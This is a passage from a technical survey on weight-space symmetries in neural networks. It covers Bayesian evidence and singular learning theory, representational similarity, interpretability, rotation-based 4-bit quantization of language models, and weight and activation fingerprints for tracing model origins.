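Copies also matter when we compare architectures. The evidence for a model is the probability of the data averaged over the prior, and the Laplace approximation estimates it by fitting a Gaussian around one peak. If the copies don't overlap, the log evidence for a network with a hidden layer of h units should include an extra ln(h!), which is 2,686 when h is 512. Leaving this term out underestimates the evidence more for wide networks than for narrow ones.

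The approximation can depend on coordinates too. Kristiadi and colleagues computed a log evidence of −212.7 for one network. When they stored each weight vector as a length and a direction and recomputed the log evidence naively, they got −227.1. Converting the metric along with the coordinates removes the difference.

### Sampling from one copy

Markov chain Monte Carlo explores the posterior with a long random walk, called a chain. In practice a chain visits very few of the copies, but this doesn't affect predictions, because every copy contains the same functions in the same proportions. In 2023 Jonas Gregor Wiese and co-authors proved that a region with one copy of each network is enough to make predictions. They also derived an upper bound on the number of chains needed to capture the different kinds of function in the posterior.

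The number of chains needed can be small because it depends on the functionally different peaks, not on their copies. With three equally likely kinds of peak, for example, finding all three takes 5.5 independent chains on average. Experiments by Wiese and co-authors suggested that such sampling is feasible, but they used networks far smaller than modern language models.

Restricting a chain to one copy, for instance by requiring sorted biases, does not in itself improve predictions. Sampling freely and then sorting each sample gives the same distribution without adding boundaries that the chain cannot cross. The restriction mainly helps in comparing chains, because two chains in different copies can appear to disagree on every weight even if they represent the same functions. Comparing their outputs avoids this problem without sorting.

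Scale causes more practical difficulty, because the curvature varies along an orbit. Plain gradient descent on (ab − 1)² is stable near (1, 1) for step sizes up to 0.5, but only up to 0.01 near (10, 0.1). Gradient-based samplers have a similar limit, so a step size that suits one part of the orbit can be far too large for another.

Olivier Laurent and co-authors later studied posteriors on a much larger scale, using thousands of trained image networks. They found that both reordering and rescaling obscure the structure of the posterior, and questioned common assumptions about how weight decay interacts with the scaling symmetry.

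### Approximating the posterior

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, often one Gaussian per weight, and adjusts it until it fits the original as closely as possible. If the copies of a peak are well separated, a Gaussian can cover only one of them. The standard measure of closeness then contains a penalty of ln(h!) for the missing copies.

The penalty matters because it varies between approximations. The prior is already symmetric, so an approximation that stays close to it covers all the copies and avoids the penalty. In 2022 Richard Kurle and co-authors showed that the penalty therefore favours approximations that learn too little from the data. In 2024 Yoav Gelberg and co-authors proposed averaging the approximation over all reorderings, and reported better predictions and a closer fit to the posterior.

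Continuous symmetries cause another problem, because orbits can curve but Gaussians stretch along straight lines. Suppose we use the Laplace approximation for the loss (ab − 1)² at (1, 1), with a prior variance of 1 and plenty of data. The Gaussian is narrow across the curve ab = 1 but has a standard deviation of 0.71 along its tangent. The point (2, 0) is two standard deviations away in that direction, and the network outputs 0 there instead of 1. The true posterior follows the curve and gives such points almost no probability.

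*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) groups parameter settings into curved sets and treats each set as a single point. Two settings belong to the same set if a smooth path connects them without changing the predictions on given data. These sets can be larger than symmetry orbits, because the predictions may still change on other inputs. Spreading probability along such a set can therefore express uncertainty about new inputs, whereas spreading it along a symmetry orbit cannot.

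### Where the number of flat directions changes

Everywhere on the curve ab = 1, there is one flat direction and one curved direction. At a singular point this simple picture breaks down. Take a neuron whose activation function squares its input, a·(bx)², and let it learn to output 0 at x = 1. The loss is

(ab²)² = a²b⁴

which is zero on both coordinate axes. Near (a, b) = (0, 1), the zero-loss settings form a single line. At the origin two lines cross, and the loss stays at zero along both. The intersecting pieces in the fibres of reducible tanh networks produce the same kind of crossing.

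The Hessian describes such points poorly. At the origin, and everywhere else on the line b = 0, all its entries are zero, although the loss does rise away from the axes. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures volume instead. Let V(ε) be the volume of settings near a given point whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks like ε^λ, apart from possible logarithmic factors, and the exponent λ is called the learning coefficient. An ordinary minimum with d curved directions and no flat ones has λ = d/2. For the squaring neuron:

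| Point (a, b) | Loss nearby | V(ε) shrinks like | λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 1) | about a² | ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| (1, 0) | about b⁴ | ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |
| (0, 0) | a²b⁴ | ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |

A region with a smaller coefficient λ has more room for nearly perfect settings, which raises its posterior probability. With n training examples, each region's negative log evidence includes a term λ·ln n. For n = 10,000, this term is 4.6 near (0, 1) and 2.3 near (1, 0). Apart from a constant factor, the posterior therefore gives the region near (1, 0) ten times as much probability, and the ratio grows like n^(1/4).

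Both points compute the zero function, so the coefficient can vary within a fibre, but it is the same throughout an orbit. Rescaling and reordering are smooth and reversible, so near any point they multiply small volumes by a nearly constant factor, which leaves the exponent unchanged. In the example with loss (ab − 1)², the strip of settings with loss below ε is seven times narrower at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1), but λ is ½ at both. The smallest coefficient on a fibre depends only on the function, the architecture and the data distribution, as long as the prior is positive and bounded on that fibre.

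Practical estimates can lose this invariance. They use a finite amount of data and sample parameter settings near the trained weights. If "near" means ordinary distance, two points on the same orbit can give different estimates.

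## What can hidden activations show if equivalent networks have different ones?

Researchers often compare hidden activations, the outputs of hidden neurons, to find out whether two networks process inputs in the same way. They also compare networks with brains, using recorded brain responses to the same inputs in place of activations. Neurons in different systems have no natural pairing, so representational similarity analysis compares pairs of inputs within each system. It takes the dot product of the two lists of activations for each pair and puts the results in a similarity matrix, with a row and a column for each input. The score for two systems is usually the correlation between the entries above the diagonal of their matrices.

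Reordering or rotating the activations doesn't change any dot product, but other function-preserving changes do. Take the network

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂)

and the inputs P = (1, 0), Q = (0, 1) and R = (1, 1). The activations are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

| Change to the network | P and Q | P and R | Q and R | Correlation with the original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
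| Swap the neurons | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Duplicate the first neuron and halve both outgoing weights | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Rescale the first neuron by 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0.59 |
| Add two cancelling neurons | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The two cancelling neurons both compute ReLU(2 − x₁ − x₂), and their outgoing weights are 1 and −1. Adding them doesn't change the function on any input, but it makes P and Q the pair with the most similar hidden activations instead of the least similar.

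### Linear networks

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out how hidden activations can vary among two-layer linear networks W₂W₁x that fit their training data as well as possible. The hidden layer only has to keep the information that the task needs, because W₂ can compensate for the rest. In one example, a network learns where items belong in a hierarchy, and with some optimal weights the hidden activations of the items form the shape of an elephant.

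They distinguish four kinds of solution, where size means the sum of squares:

| Solution | What it minimizes besides the training error | Similarity matrix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General | Nothing | Nearly arbitrary |
| Least squares | Size of the product W₂W₁ | Nearly arbitrary |
| Smallest representation norm | Size of the hidden activations plus size of W₂ | Unique |
| Smallest weight norm | Size of W₁ plus size of W₂ | Unique |

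The two unique matrices generally differ. They agree if the input features are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

Performance on new data and robustness to input noise depend only on the product W₂W₁, so neither requires either of the last two kinds of solution. But the hidden activations multiply any noise in W₂, and W₂ multiplies any noise in W₁, so the expected error from weight noise grows with the size of the activations and of W₂. If the two noise levels are suitably scaled, the solutions with the smallest representation norm are exactly those that minimize this error.

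### One hidden layer of nonlinear neurons

Marvin Theiss and co-authors extend this analysis to nonlinear networks in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*. Their test for equivalence is easiest to state for ReLU, which we can write as

ReLU(z) = |z|/2 + z/2

The first term produces a crease and the second is linear. Neurons that share a crease form a group, regardless of which side of it they are active on. The sum of the group's outgoing weights, each multiplied by the norm of that neuron's incoming weights and bias, determines how much the slope changes at the crease. The remainder of the function is linear, apart from a constant. Two networks are symmetry-equivalent exactly when they have the same sum at every crease and the same remainder, even if their widths differ.

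The function determines these quantities, so for ReLU networks with one hidden layer the test covers the whole fibre. Theiss and colleagues don't claim this for every activation function, and they don't treat deeper networks.

They prove that any combination of these symmetries acts on the hidden activations through three operations and their reverses: adding a neuron's activations, duplicating them and scaling them. The similarity matrix then splits into an essential part, which comes from neurons whose crease is visible in the function, and an auxiliary part, which comes from neurons whose creases cancel or whose output is constant. In the example with P, Q and R, the cancelling pair adds an auxiliary similarity of 2 between P and Q. Rescaling can make any neuron's contribution to the matrix arbitrarily large or small, as long as it stays positive.

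Wider networks have room for more auxiliary neurons, so more similarity matrices are compatible with the same function. If we compare n inputs, none of which is a weighted sum of the others with weights that add up to 1, then n(n − 1)/2 − 1 auxiliary neurons are enough to bring the correlation with any reference matrix, including one from a brain, as close to 1 or −1 as we like. That is two neurons for P, Q and R, and 4,949 for 100 images.

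The inputs −1, 0 and 1 don't meet this condition, because 0 is the average of the other two. A ReLU neuron that is on at both −1 and 1 is also on at 0, so the similarity between −1 and 1 can't exceed the average of the other two similarities. Some reference matrices are therefore unattainable.

### The XOR experiment

Theiss and colleagues trained 1,000 ReLU networks with two hidden neurons on XOR, the task of deciding whether two numbers, each 1 or −1, have different signs. The 296 networks that reached almost zero loss fell into six types, which form two families with creases along different diagonals. One type from each family, rescaled to give round numbers, is:

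- **First network:** 2·ReLU(t) − ReLU(t + 1) + ½, where t = (x₂ − x₁)/2
- **Second network:** ReLU(s + 1) − 2·ReLU(s) − ½, where s = (x₁ + x₂)/2

Both outputs are positive exactly when the signs differ, but the functions are not the same away from the four training points. Now give the first network two more neurons, each computing ReLU(3s + 3) with an outgoing weight of zero. This doesn't change its function. With A = (−1, −1), B = (1, −1), C = (−1, 1) and D = (1, 1), the similarities are:

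| Network | AB | AC | AD | BC | BD | CD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| First, with two extra neurons | 0 | 2 | 1 | 18 | 36 | 38 |

The first and second networks have a correlation of −0.03. After the addition, the first network has a correlation of 0.998 with the second and 0.02 with its own earlier version. The correlation therefore does not show whether two networks compute the same function.

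### When the smallest norm gives a unique answer

One way to remove the ambiguity is to compare only the equivalent settings with the smallest sum of squared parameters. These settings have no neurons whose outputs cancel, because such neurons increase the sum without contributing to the function. Their neurons are also balanced, meaning that each neuron's incoming weights and bias have the same sum of squares as its outgoing weights.

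A neuron's contribution to the similarity matrix is proportional to the square of its incoming norm, so balance also determines how much each neuron counts. Suppose a neuron has an incoming norm of 1, with the bias included, and an outgoing norm of 4. Balancing makes both norms 2, so the square of the incoming norm becomes 4. That equals the product of the two norms, which rescaling can't change and which measures the neuron's effect on the slope of the function. At the smallest norm, features therefore count in proportion to their contribution to the function. Splitting a balanced neuron into several balanced copies changes neither the norm nor the matrix.

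For ReLU networks, Theiss and colleagues prove that the smallest-norm similarity matrix is unique under two conditions. One is that neurons with visible creases can produce the whole function within the available width, without relying on cancellation. The function f(x) = x fails this condition because it equals ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), where the two creases cancel.

The second condition ensures that there is only one way to divide the work at each crease between neurons that are on at one side and neurons that are on at the other. For a network with one neuron per crease and one output, multiply each neuron's incoming weights and bias by its outgoing weight. The resulting vectors must be linearly independent. A tent-shaped function that rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0 and falls back to 0 at x = 1 fails this test. We can write it in two ways:

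ReLU(x + 1) − 2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

ReLU(1 − x) − 2·ReLU(−x) + ReLU(−x − 1)

In the first version, the vectors are (1, 1), (−2, 0) and (1, −1), which add up to zero. After balancing, both versions have the smallest norm, but at x = 2 every neuron is on in the first and off in the second. With three to five neurons, a network with the smallest norm can have either of these two similarity matrices, but no others. With six or more, it can also have any mixture of the two.

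All six types of XOR solution satisfy both conditions, so each of their functions has one smallest-norm matrix at every width from two upwards.

If we minimize the representation norm instead, the result depends on the chosen inputs, and a minimum may not exist. For example, if the only inputs are −1, 0 and 1, ReLU(x − 2) is zero on all of them, so we can scale up the incoming weight and bias without increasing the norm while the outgoing weight shrinks towards zero.

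### Are trained networks arbitrary members of their fibres?

One objection to all these constructions is that nobody adds cancelling neurons to a trained network. Training does not select at random among the weights that compute the same function, and weight decay favours small, balanced weights.

Some of Braun and colleagues' experiments support this reply. They trained ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden neurons on handwritten digits, starting from small weights, and the similarity matrix reflected the digit classes. They then rescaled neurons, duplicated them or added neurons with no outgoing weight. These changes did not affect test error, but when the researchers added noise to the weights, test error rose faster in the altered networks than in the originals. Duplication did less harm because the noise in the copies partly averaged out. The trained networks thus behaved like the small-norm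 solutions of the linear theory. The evidence comes from eight random starts on one easy task.

It is more doubtful that trained networks meet the exact conditions. The small networks that Şimşek and colleagues trained contained groups of neurons whose outgoing weights cancelled, so training does not always remove auxiliary features. The starting scale can also persist through a long training run. The uniqueness theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer, so it doesn't establish whether a large language model has a unique smallest-norm geometry or whether training reaches it.

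Training also helps explain why separately trained networks often develop similar representations. One proposal is that harder tasks have fewer solutions, which forces networks to become alike. Theiss and colleagues object that larger networks have more freedom, so if networks grow as their tasks get harder, the range of possible representations need not shrink. If they are right, similarity between trained networks is partly evidence about how training selects weights, not only about the task.

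### Claims about neurons, directions and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a network's weights produce its behaviour. Its claims differ in how well they survive a change to an equivalent setting:

| Claim | Does it survive? |
| --- | --- |
| A ReLU neuron responds to a certain pattern | Yes, under reordering and rescaling |
| One neuron's activations are larger than another's | Not under rescaling |
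| Coordinate 138 of the residual stream has a certain meaning | Not under rotation |
| Two directions in the residual stream are perpendicular | Yes, under rotation |
| Two keys in an attention head are perpendicular | Not under a general invertible matrix |
| One token attends strongly to another | Yes |
| One head reads what an earlier head writes | Yes, if we measure it with products of their weight matrices |

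Deleting a neuron to see whether it matters can be misleading. Rescaling doesn't affect the result, but duplication does, because each copy produces only part of the effect. Neurons that cancel each other can also appear important. In the first example, the output at P is 1, and deleting the cancelling neuron with outgoing weight −1 raises it to 2, although the pair contributes nothing.

A decoder that reads information from the activations is also specific to one representative. Braun and colleagues trained a linear decoder on a network's hidden layer, then moved the network's weights at random among optimal settings, and the decoder's error rose quickly. Training a new decoder can often recover the information, so the claim that a layer contains some information is more robust than the claim that the information lies in a particular direction.

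### Privileged bases

A layer has a privileged basis if its coordinate directions differ from other directions in a way that matters. ReLU creates one by acting on each coordinate separately. The radial activations that Zhao and colleagues list instead multiply the whole vector by a factor that depends only on its length, so they commute with every rotation and don't create a privileged basis.

The residual stream of a transformer with RMSNorm can also rotate freely, so the architecture creates no privileged basis there. But an optimizer such as Adam can favour certain axes. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 1). Adam's first step changes both weights by about the same amount, so it points about 27 degrees away from the direction of steepest descent. If we rotate the coordinates so that the gradient lies along one axis, Adam's first step lies along that axis too.

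Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained pairs of transformers that initially differed only by a rotation of the queries and keys within each head. Gradient descent and a version of Adam with one shared adaptive step size both kept the two models functionally indistinguishable. Under ordinary Adam, the models diverged at the first step about 10,000 times as much as a control pair that differed by a tiny random change. By the end of training, the relative distance between the Adam pair's query-key products was 56%.

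Muon is also equivariant to these rotations. But attention weights can be transformed by general invertible matrices without changing the network's function, and *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) concludes that no standard optimizer is equivariant to transformer reparameterization.

For interpretability, this means that the coordinates of a model trained with Adam may be special even where the architecture treats all directions alike. Singh's experiments show that training depends on the axes, but not that individual axes acquire meanings people can understand.

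### Splitting the weights into mechanisms

Most interpretability methods look for meaningful directions in the activations. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that these methods do not yet provide a canonical way to divide a model into reusable mechanisms. Parameter decomposition instead divides the weights. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), the components are vectors in parameter space that add up to the original weights, and any one input should need as few of them as possible.

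Requiring that few components be active on each input can decide between decompositions that are equally good algebraically. For example, the 2 × 2 identity matrix is the sum of two rank-one matrices along the axes, or of two along the diagonals. If every input lies on one of the axes, each input activates one component of the first decomposition but both components of the second.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied this idea to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their method has three main parts:

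1. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, plus a remainder that it tries to keep small.
2. A second network estimates how much each piece matters at each token. Training penalizes high estimates, so that few pieces count as important.
3. The method weakens or removes the unimportant pieces in many combinations, some random and some chosen to do as much damage as possible. Training tries to keep the model's predictions the same in every case.

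The third step is stricter than removing all the unimportant pieces at once. If two pieces cancel each other out, removing only one has an effect while removing both does not, so both count as important.

The decomposition produced about 10,000 active pieces, of which an average of 205 mattered at each token. Many had recognizable roles, and those in attention layers typically spanned several heads. Keeping only the pieces with nonzero estimated importance raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. In a search for the most damaging combination of pieces to remove, the divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. The pieces therefore do not yet meet the method's own standard of being removable in any combination, though Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that complete robustness would be desirable.

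Parameter decomposition handles some redundancy better than analyzing single neurons does. In the example with P, Q and R, one rank-one piece can supply the incoming weights of both cancelling neurons. Weakening or removing that piece changes both neurons equally, so they still cancel. The method can therefore correctly treat the piece as unimportant.

We can also carry a decomposition over to equivalent weights. If we multiply a head's query matrix by an invertible matrix and adjust its key matrix to compensate, we can transform every piece in the same way. The pieces still have rank one, and removing any combination of them has the same effect on the output as before. But running the method again on the new weights might give a different decomposition, because its penalty on the remainder uses the ordinary sum of squares, which depends on the representative.

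## How is the freedom in the weights used to compress and trace language models?

Rounding equivalent weights to a few bits breaks their equivalence. Some members of an orbit tolerate rounding much better than others, so compression methods look for one that does. The same freedom makes it harder to tell whether one released model derives from another, because equivalent weights can look unrelated.

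### Why a few large values spoil rounding

Quantization stores numbers with fewer bits. Language models usually use 16 bits for each weight and activation. Four bits allow only 16 levels, and the simplest scheme spaces them evenly around zero, with a step of one seventh of the largest absolute value. Quantizing the weights saves memory, and quantizing the activations too lets the hardware multiply 4-bit numbers, which is faster. Most of the methods below also quantize the KV cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens.

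A single very large value makes the quantization step too coarse for all the others. *SignRot* (Gim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a vector of 11,008 activations in LLaMA2-7B in which one entry is 1,510 and the others together have a norm of about 58. The step is then 216, so every entry except the largest rounds to zero.

Rotation spreads such an outlier over several coordinates. Rotating (10, 0) by 45 degrees gives (7.07, 7.07), which halves the square of the largest value from 100 to 50. The rounding error is at most half a step, so the bound on the squared error also halves. The gain is larger with more coordinates, because a suitable rotation turns one outlier of size M among d coordinates into d values of size M/√d. For the vector in LLaMA2-7B, the largest value falls from 1,510 to about 14.

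The next layer can undo the rotation without extra computation. Suppose it multiplies (10, 0) by the weights (3, 1), which gives 30. Rotating these weights by 45 degrees too gives (1.41, 2.83), and their product with (7.07, 7.07) is again 30. In a transformer with RMSNorm, the residual stream can be rotated this way. Both the rotation and its inverse merge into the stored weights, so the model computes exactly the same function before any rounding.

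### From scaling to rotation

An earlier method, SmoothQuant, instead uses scale factors to shrink the activation channels that contain outliers and enlarge the corresponding weights. In the example, dividing the first activation by 4 gives (2.5, 0), and the weights become (12, 1). *DFRot* (2024) argues that this only moves the outlier from the activations into the weights. SmoothQuant works at 8 bits but loses much of the model's accuracy at 4 bits. LLaMA-2 7B answers 66.9% of questions correctly on eight reasoning tests at full precision, but only about 39% after SmoothQuant has reduced weights, activations and KV cache to 4 bits.

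*SliceGPT* (2024) shrinks models by rotating the residual stream and then deleting rows and columns of their weight matrices. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) applies the same rotation invariance to quantization. It uses randomized Hadamard matrices, which are orthogonal and have entries of equal absolute value, so they spread every outlier evenly across the coordinates. Multiplying a vector of length d by such a matrix takes only about d·log d operations.

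Some of QuaRot's rotations can't be merged into the weights. The activation function in the feed-forward part and the rotary position encoding between queries and keys both block a general rotation, so the model has to apply a Hadamard matrix in these places while it runs. This preserves the function the network computes, but it adds a step and so goes beyond choosing among equivalent weights. Learned rotations are usually too slow for these places, as *LightRot* (2026) points out.

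With everything at 4 bits, QuaRot kept 99% of LLaMA2-70B's accuracy on reasoning tests. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose by at most 0.47.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SpinQuant*, then showed that the choice of rotation strongly affects the accuracy of the quantized model. They applied 100 random rotations to LLaMA-2 7B and quantized its weights and activations to 4 bits. All 100 versions compute the same function before rounding, but after rounding the best was 13 percentage points more accurate than the worst. When the rotations were random Hadamard matrices, the gap was still about 6 points.

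SpinQuant therefore learns rotations to lower the loss of the quantized model. It keeps the original weights fixed and uses an optimizer that keeps the rotation matrices orthogonal. For LLaMA-2 7B, 100 steps on 800 text samples took about 25 minutes and gave a better result than any of the random rotations. With weights, activations and KV cache at 4 bits, accuracy was 64.0%, 2.9 points below full precision.

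### Turning outliers into an offset

Newer methods also use the fact that a quantizer need not center its levels on zero. An asymmetric quantizer places its 16 levels between the smallest and largest value, so an amount that all the values share costs nothing. Take the vector (10, 0.6, −0.5, 0.4) and a Hadamard matrix with entries ±½:

| Version | Values to round | Step | Total squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
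| Original | (10, 0.6, −0.5, 0.4) | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Rotated, outlier spread with mixed signs | (5.25, −4.25, 5.35, −5.15) | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Rotated, outlier spread with equal signs | (5.25, 4.25, 5.35, 5.15) | 0.07 | 0.001 |

In the second row, the values form two clusters with a gap between them, which wastes most of the levels. Gim and colleagues found such clusters in real models wherever one outlier outweighs the rest of the vector. Their SignRot method finds the coordinate with the largest outlier on a sample text and flips signs so that this coordinate contributes the same amount to every value, as in the third row. SignRot is applied to the input of the last matrix in each feed-forward part, where the largest outliers occur.

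They compared several methods with weights, activations and KV cache at 4 bits. Accuracy is the average over six reasoning tests:

| Method | LLaMA3-8B perplexity | LLaMA3-8B accuracy | LLaMA3-70B perplexity | LLaMA3-70B accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 bits | 6.14 | 73.2% | 2.86 | 80.0% |
| QuaRot | 8.16 | 65.8% | 6.60 | 70.5% |
| SpinQuant | 7.85 | 68.0% | 6.38 | 71.2% |
| QuaRot with SignRot | 7.85 | 67.3% | 5.88 | 72.7% |
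| DartQuant | 7.49 | 69.3% | 4.93 | 76.4% |
| DartQuant with SignRot | 7.40 | 69.0% | 4.86 | 76.0% |

DartQuant learns a rotation that gives the activations a distribution suited to rounding, and learning it takes less computation than SpinQuant's training. DartQuant accounts for most of the progress in the table. Much of SignRot's gain over QuaRot comes from the asymmetric quantizer, which QuaRot does not normally use. With that quantizer, QuaRot alone reaches a perplexity of 6.16 and an accuracy of 72.3% on LLaMA3-70B. On LLaMA2-7B, where Gim and colleagues averaged ten runs, adding SignRot made almost no difference.

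On a single consumer graphics card, quantizing LLaMA2-7B with QuaRot and SignRot reduced peak memory from 13.8 to 4.3 gigabytes and made the model 1.65 times as fast.

*OffQ* (Wang, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) extends the offset idea. It rotates the activations so that the main outlier lies in a single coordinate, then spreads it equally over a group of 128 coordinates, whose shared offset absorbs it. On Llama 3-8B, OffQ averaged 65.5% accuracy on eight tests, compared with 67.1% at 16 bits, 63.8% for SpinQuant and 62.1% for QuaRot. On the 70B model, OSTQuant, which combines rotation with scaling, was slightly more accurate, at 71.2% to OffQ's 70.6%. The comparison is slightly uneven because Wang and colleagues took the other methods' results from earlier papers, and the extra numbers for each group bring OffQ's activations to 4.25 bits each.

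Their results also show that a random rotation can fail completely. With QuaRot, the perplexity of Qwen 2.5-7B rose from 6.8 to 4,036, while that of the 14B version rose only from 5.3 to 6.8. Qwen 2.5 has biases in its attention layers, which Wang and colleagues identify as an additional source of outliers. With OffQ, the 7B model had an accuracy of 66.2%, compared with 68.5% at 16 bits.

### The best representative depends on the next step

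Deleting coordinates works best when a rotation concentrates the signal in as few of them as possible, whereas rounding usually works best when the rotation spreads the signal out. For example, the vector (10, 0) is ideal for deletion, and the same vector rotated to (7.07, 7.07) is ideal for rounding.

How much the choice of rotation matters also depends on the number of bits. Ashkboos and colleagues report that at 6 or 8 bits, LLaMA-2 models lose nothing even with random rotations and simple rounding, so a better rotation can help little. At 4 bits, the choice of rotation can change accuracy by several points.

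Even for a fixed number of bits, the rotation that is best for average text prediction can be worse for a particular skill. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) trained a rotation for Qwen3-1.7B in the style of SpinQuant. The rotation improved perplexity from 10.86 to 10.62 but lowered two retrieval scores by 0.036 and 0.029.

### Tracing a model's origin

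Companies release the weights of many language models under licences with conditions, and others build on these models. A developer may want to check whether a supposedly new model derives from an older one. Comparing the weights directly can miss the connection, because anyone who has the weights can change them with very little computation and keep the model's function the same. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, reordered the coordinates of Llama-3.1-8B throughout the model. The cosine similarity to the original weights fell to 0.04, although the function was the same up to rounding.

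An exact equivalence test, like those for some ReLU networks, would not help much either, because most derived models have been fine-tuned, pruned, quantized or merged and no longer compute the same function as the original. An investigator needs a fingerprint, a set of numbers that stays nearly the same under such processing but differs between models with separate origins.

### Fingerprints from the weights

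One way to trace a model is to use products of weight matrices that the symmetries leave unchanged. HuRef (2024) combines these products with the embeddings of selected tokens and compares the results for two models using a score called invariant-terms cosine similarity (ICS). In Tang and colleagues' reordering tests, ICS stayed at 1.0000.

*SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) uses only the weights. For each of the first eight layers, it computes the 256 largest singular values of the query-key product W_Q·W_Kᵀ and the 256 largest eigenvalues of W_QᵀW_K. Neither the invertible-matrix freedom of queries and keys nor a reordering of the residual stream changes these lists. In the earlier example where the query-key product has 6 and 0.5 on its diagonal, both lists are (6, 0.5).

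SELF scales each list to length 1 and adds up the absolute differences between two models. A total below 24 counts as a match. When Zhang and colleagues applied invertible matrices to the attention heads of OPT-1.3B, the fingerprint changed by at most 0.03. On a benchmark of 65 models from seven families, SELF classified 99.6% of pairs correctly, compared with 98.3% for ICS. They chose the threshold of 24 partly because it gave the highest accuracy on this benchmark, so 99.6% is somewhat optimistic. However, accuracy stayed above 99% for any threshold from 22 to 26.

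In *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) reduce a model to eight numbers. They use the singular values of the gate matrix in each feed-forward layer to calculate how many directions the matrix effectively uses. For example, two equal singular values count as 2 directions, while 6 and 0.5 count as about 1.3. They then average these counts within each of eight groups of layers, which gives a profile of the model from its first layers to its last. The score for two models is the squared correlation between their profiles.

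On a first set of 29 pairs, this method separated related from unrelated models perfectly. On a larger set of 120 pairs, with a threshold of 0.9, it recognized 90% of the related pairs and wrongly matched 4.4% of the unrelated ones. At that rate, a search through 10,000 unrelated models would produce about 440 false matches. He and colleagues say that false matches and merged models still need study.

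### Fingerprints from activity

Other methods run both models on the same texts and compare their hidden activations. REEF, from 2025, does this with centered kernel alignment (CKA). Like representational similarity analysis, CKA is unaffected by reordering or rotating the activations.

Tang and colleagues tested six fingerprints on 56 models from seven families, which gave 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. They counted a score of at least 0.5 as a match:

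| Fingerprint | What it compares | Related pairs recognized | Unrelated pairs wrongly matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PCS | Weights directly (without the quantized models) | 91.7% | 0% |
| ICS | Invariant products of weights | 93.9% | 0% |
| REEF | Hidden activations | 100% | 100% |
| CREF | Responses along directions for chosen concepts | 100% | 97.9% |
| AttnDiff | Changes in attention between paired prompts | 100% | 71.4% |
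| TrFP | Sizes of each layer's updates | 100% | 0% |

REEF matched every pair. A higher threshold would remove many of the false matches, but not all, because the scores of related and unrelated pairs overlap. Tang and colleagues found two reasons for the high scores. First, with 200 texts and 8,192 coordinates, even independent random numbers get a CKA of 0.976, which a standard correction reduces to 0.001. Second, training makes models more alike. After the correction, unrelated trained models still had an average CKA of 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the same architectures with random weights.

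Tang and colleagues' own method, TrFP, measures how strongly each layer changes a token's vector, how this differs from the layer before, and how far the vector has moved from its starting point. These measurements use only lengths, which reordering and rotation preserve. The method then compares which texts produce larger or smaller values than average at each layer. Tang and colleagues reported TrFP's perfect result themselves, and the method requires the test texts to stay secret. When they trained a model to lower its TrFP score, the score fell to nearly −1 on the texts used in that training but stayed above 0.5 on other texts.

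*FNF* (Liu, Ning et al., 2026) borrows a technique from brain imaging. It finds 64 groups of coordinates that tend to be active together in each model and compares how their activity varies over ten texts. The score is the highest average rank correlation between any group in one model and any group in the other. FNF recognized models after pruning had removed half of their parameters, with scores from 0.50 to 0.97, and linked a merged model to its three sources, with scores from 0.84 to 0.96. It also gave 0.57 for Mistral-7B and Solar-10.7B, which reuses Mistral's weights in a deeper network, whereas CKA gave 0.32.

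Two models that share LLaMA 2's architecture but not its weights scored 0.21 and 0.30, below the threshold of 0.5. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.54, almost as high as Mistral and Solar. The FNF paper treats this as correct because the models belong to the same family, but Tang and colleagues count Qwen2.5 models of different sizes as unrelated because none derives from another. A score in this range may therefore reflect similar training instead of copied weights. The tests covered reordering and scaling but not rotation, which would mix the coordinates that make up the groups.

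### Why invariance is not enough

A fingerprint must be invariant under exact symmetries, or it can miss a copy that computes the same function. Invariance is not enough, however, because the number of layers is also invariant and barely helps identify a model. REEF has a milder form of this problem.

An invariant can also change too much when training continues. The next table compares Llama 2 7B with models that derive from it. The first three scores come from Tang and colleagues and indicate a match from 0.5 upwards, while SELF's distance, from Zhang and colleagues, indicates a match below 24:

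| Derived model | ICS | REEF | TrFP | SELF distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WizardMath (1.8 billion more tokens) | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.5 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2 (13 billion) | 0.463 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.2 |
| CodeLlama (500 billion) | 0.018 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 12.7 |
| Llemma (700 billion) | 0.016 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 12.7 |
| Sheared-LLaMA, pruned to 1.3 billion parameters | 0.450 | 0.674 | 0.884 | 23.3 |

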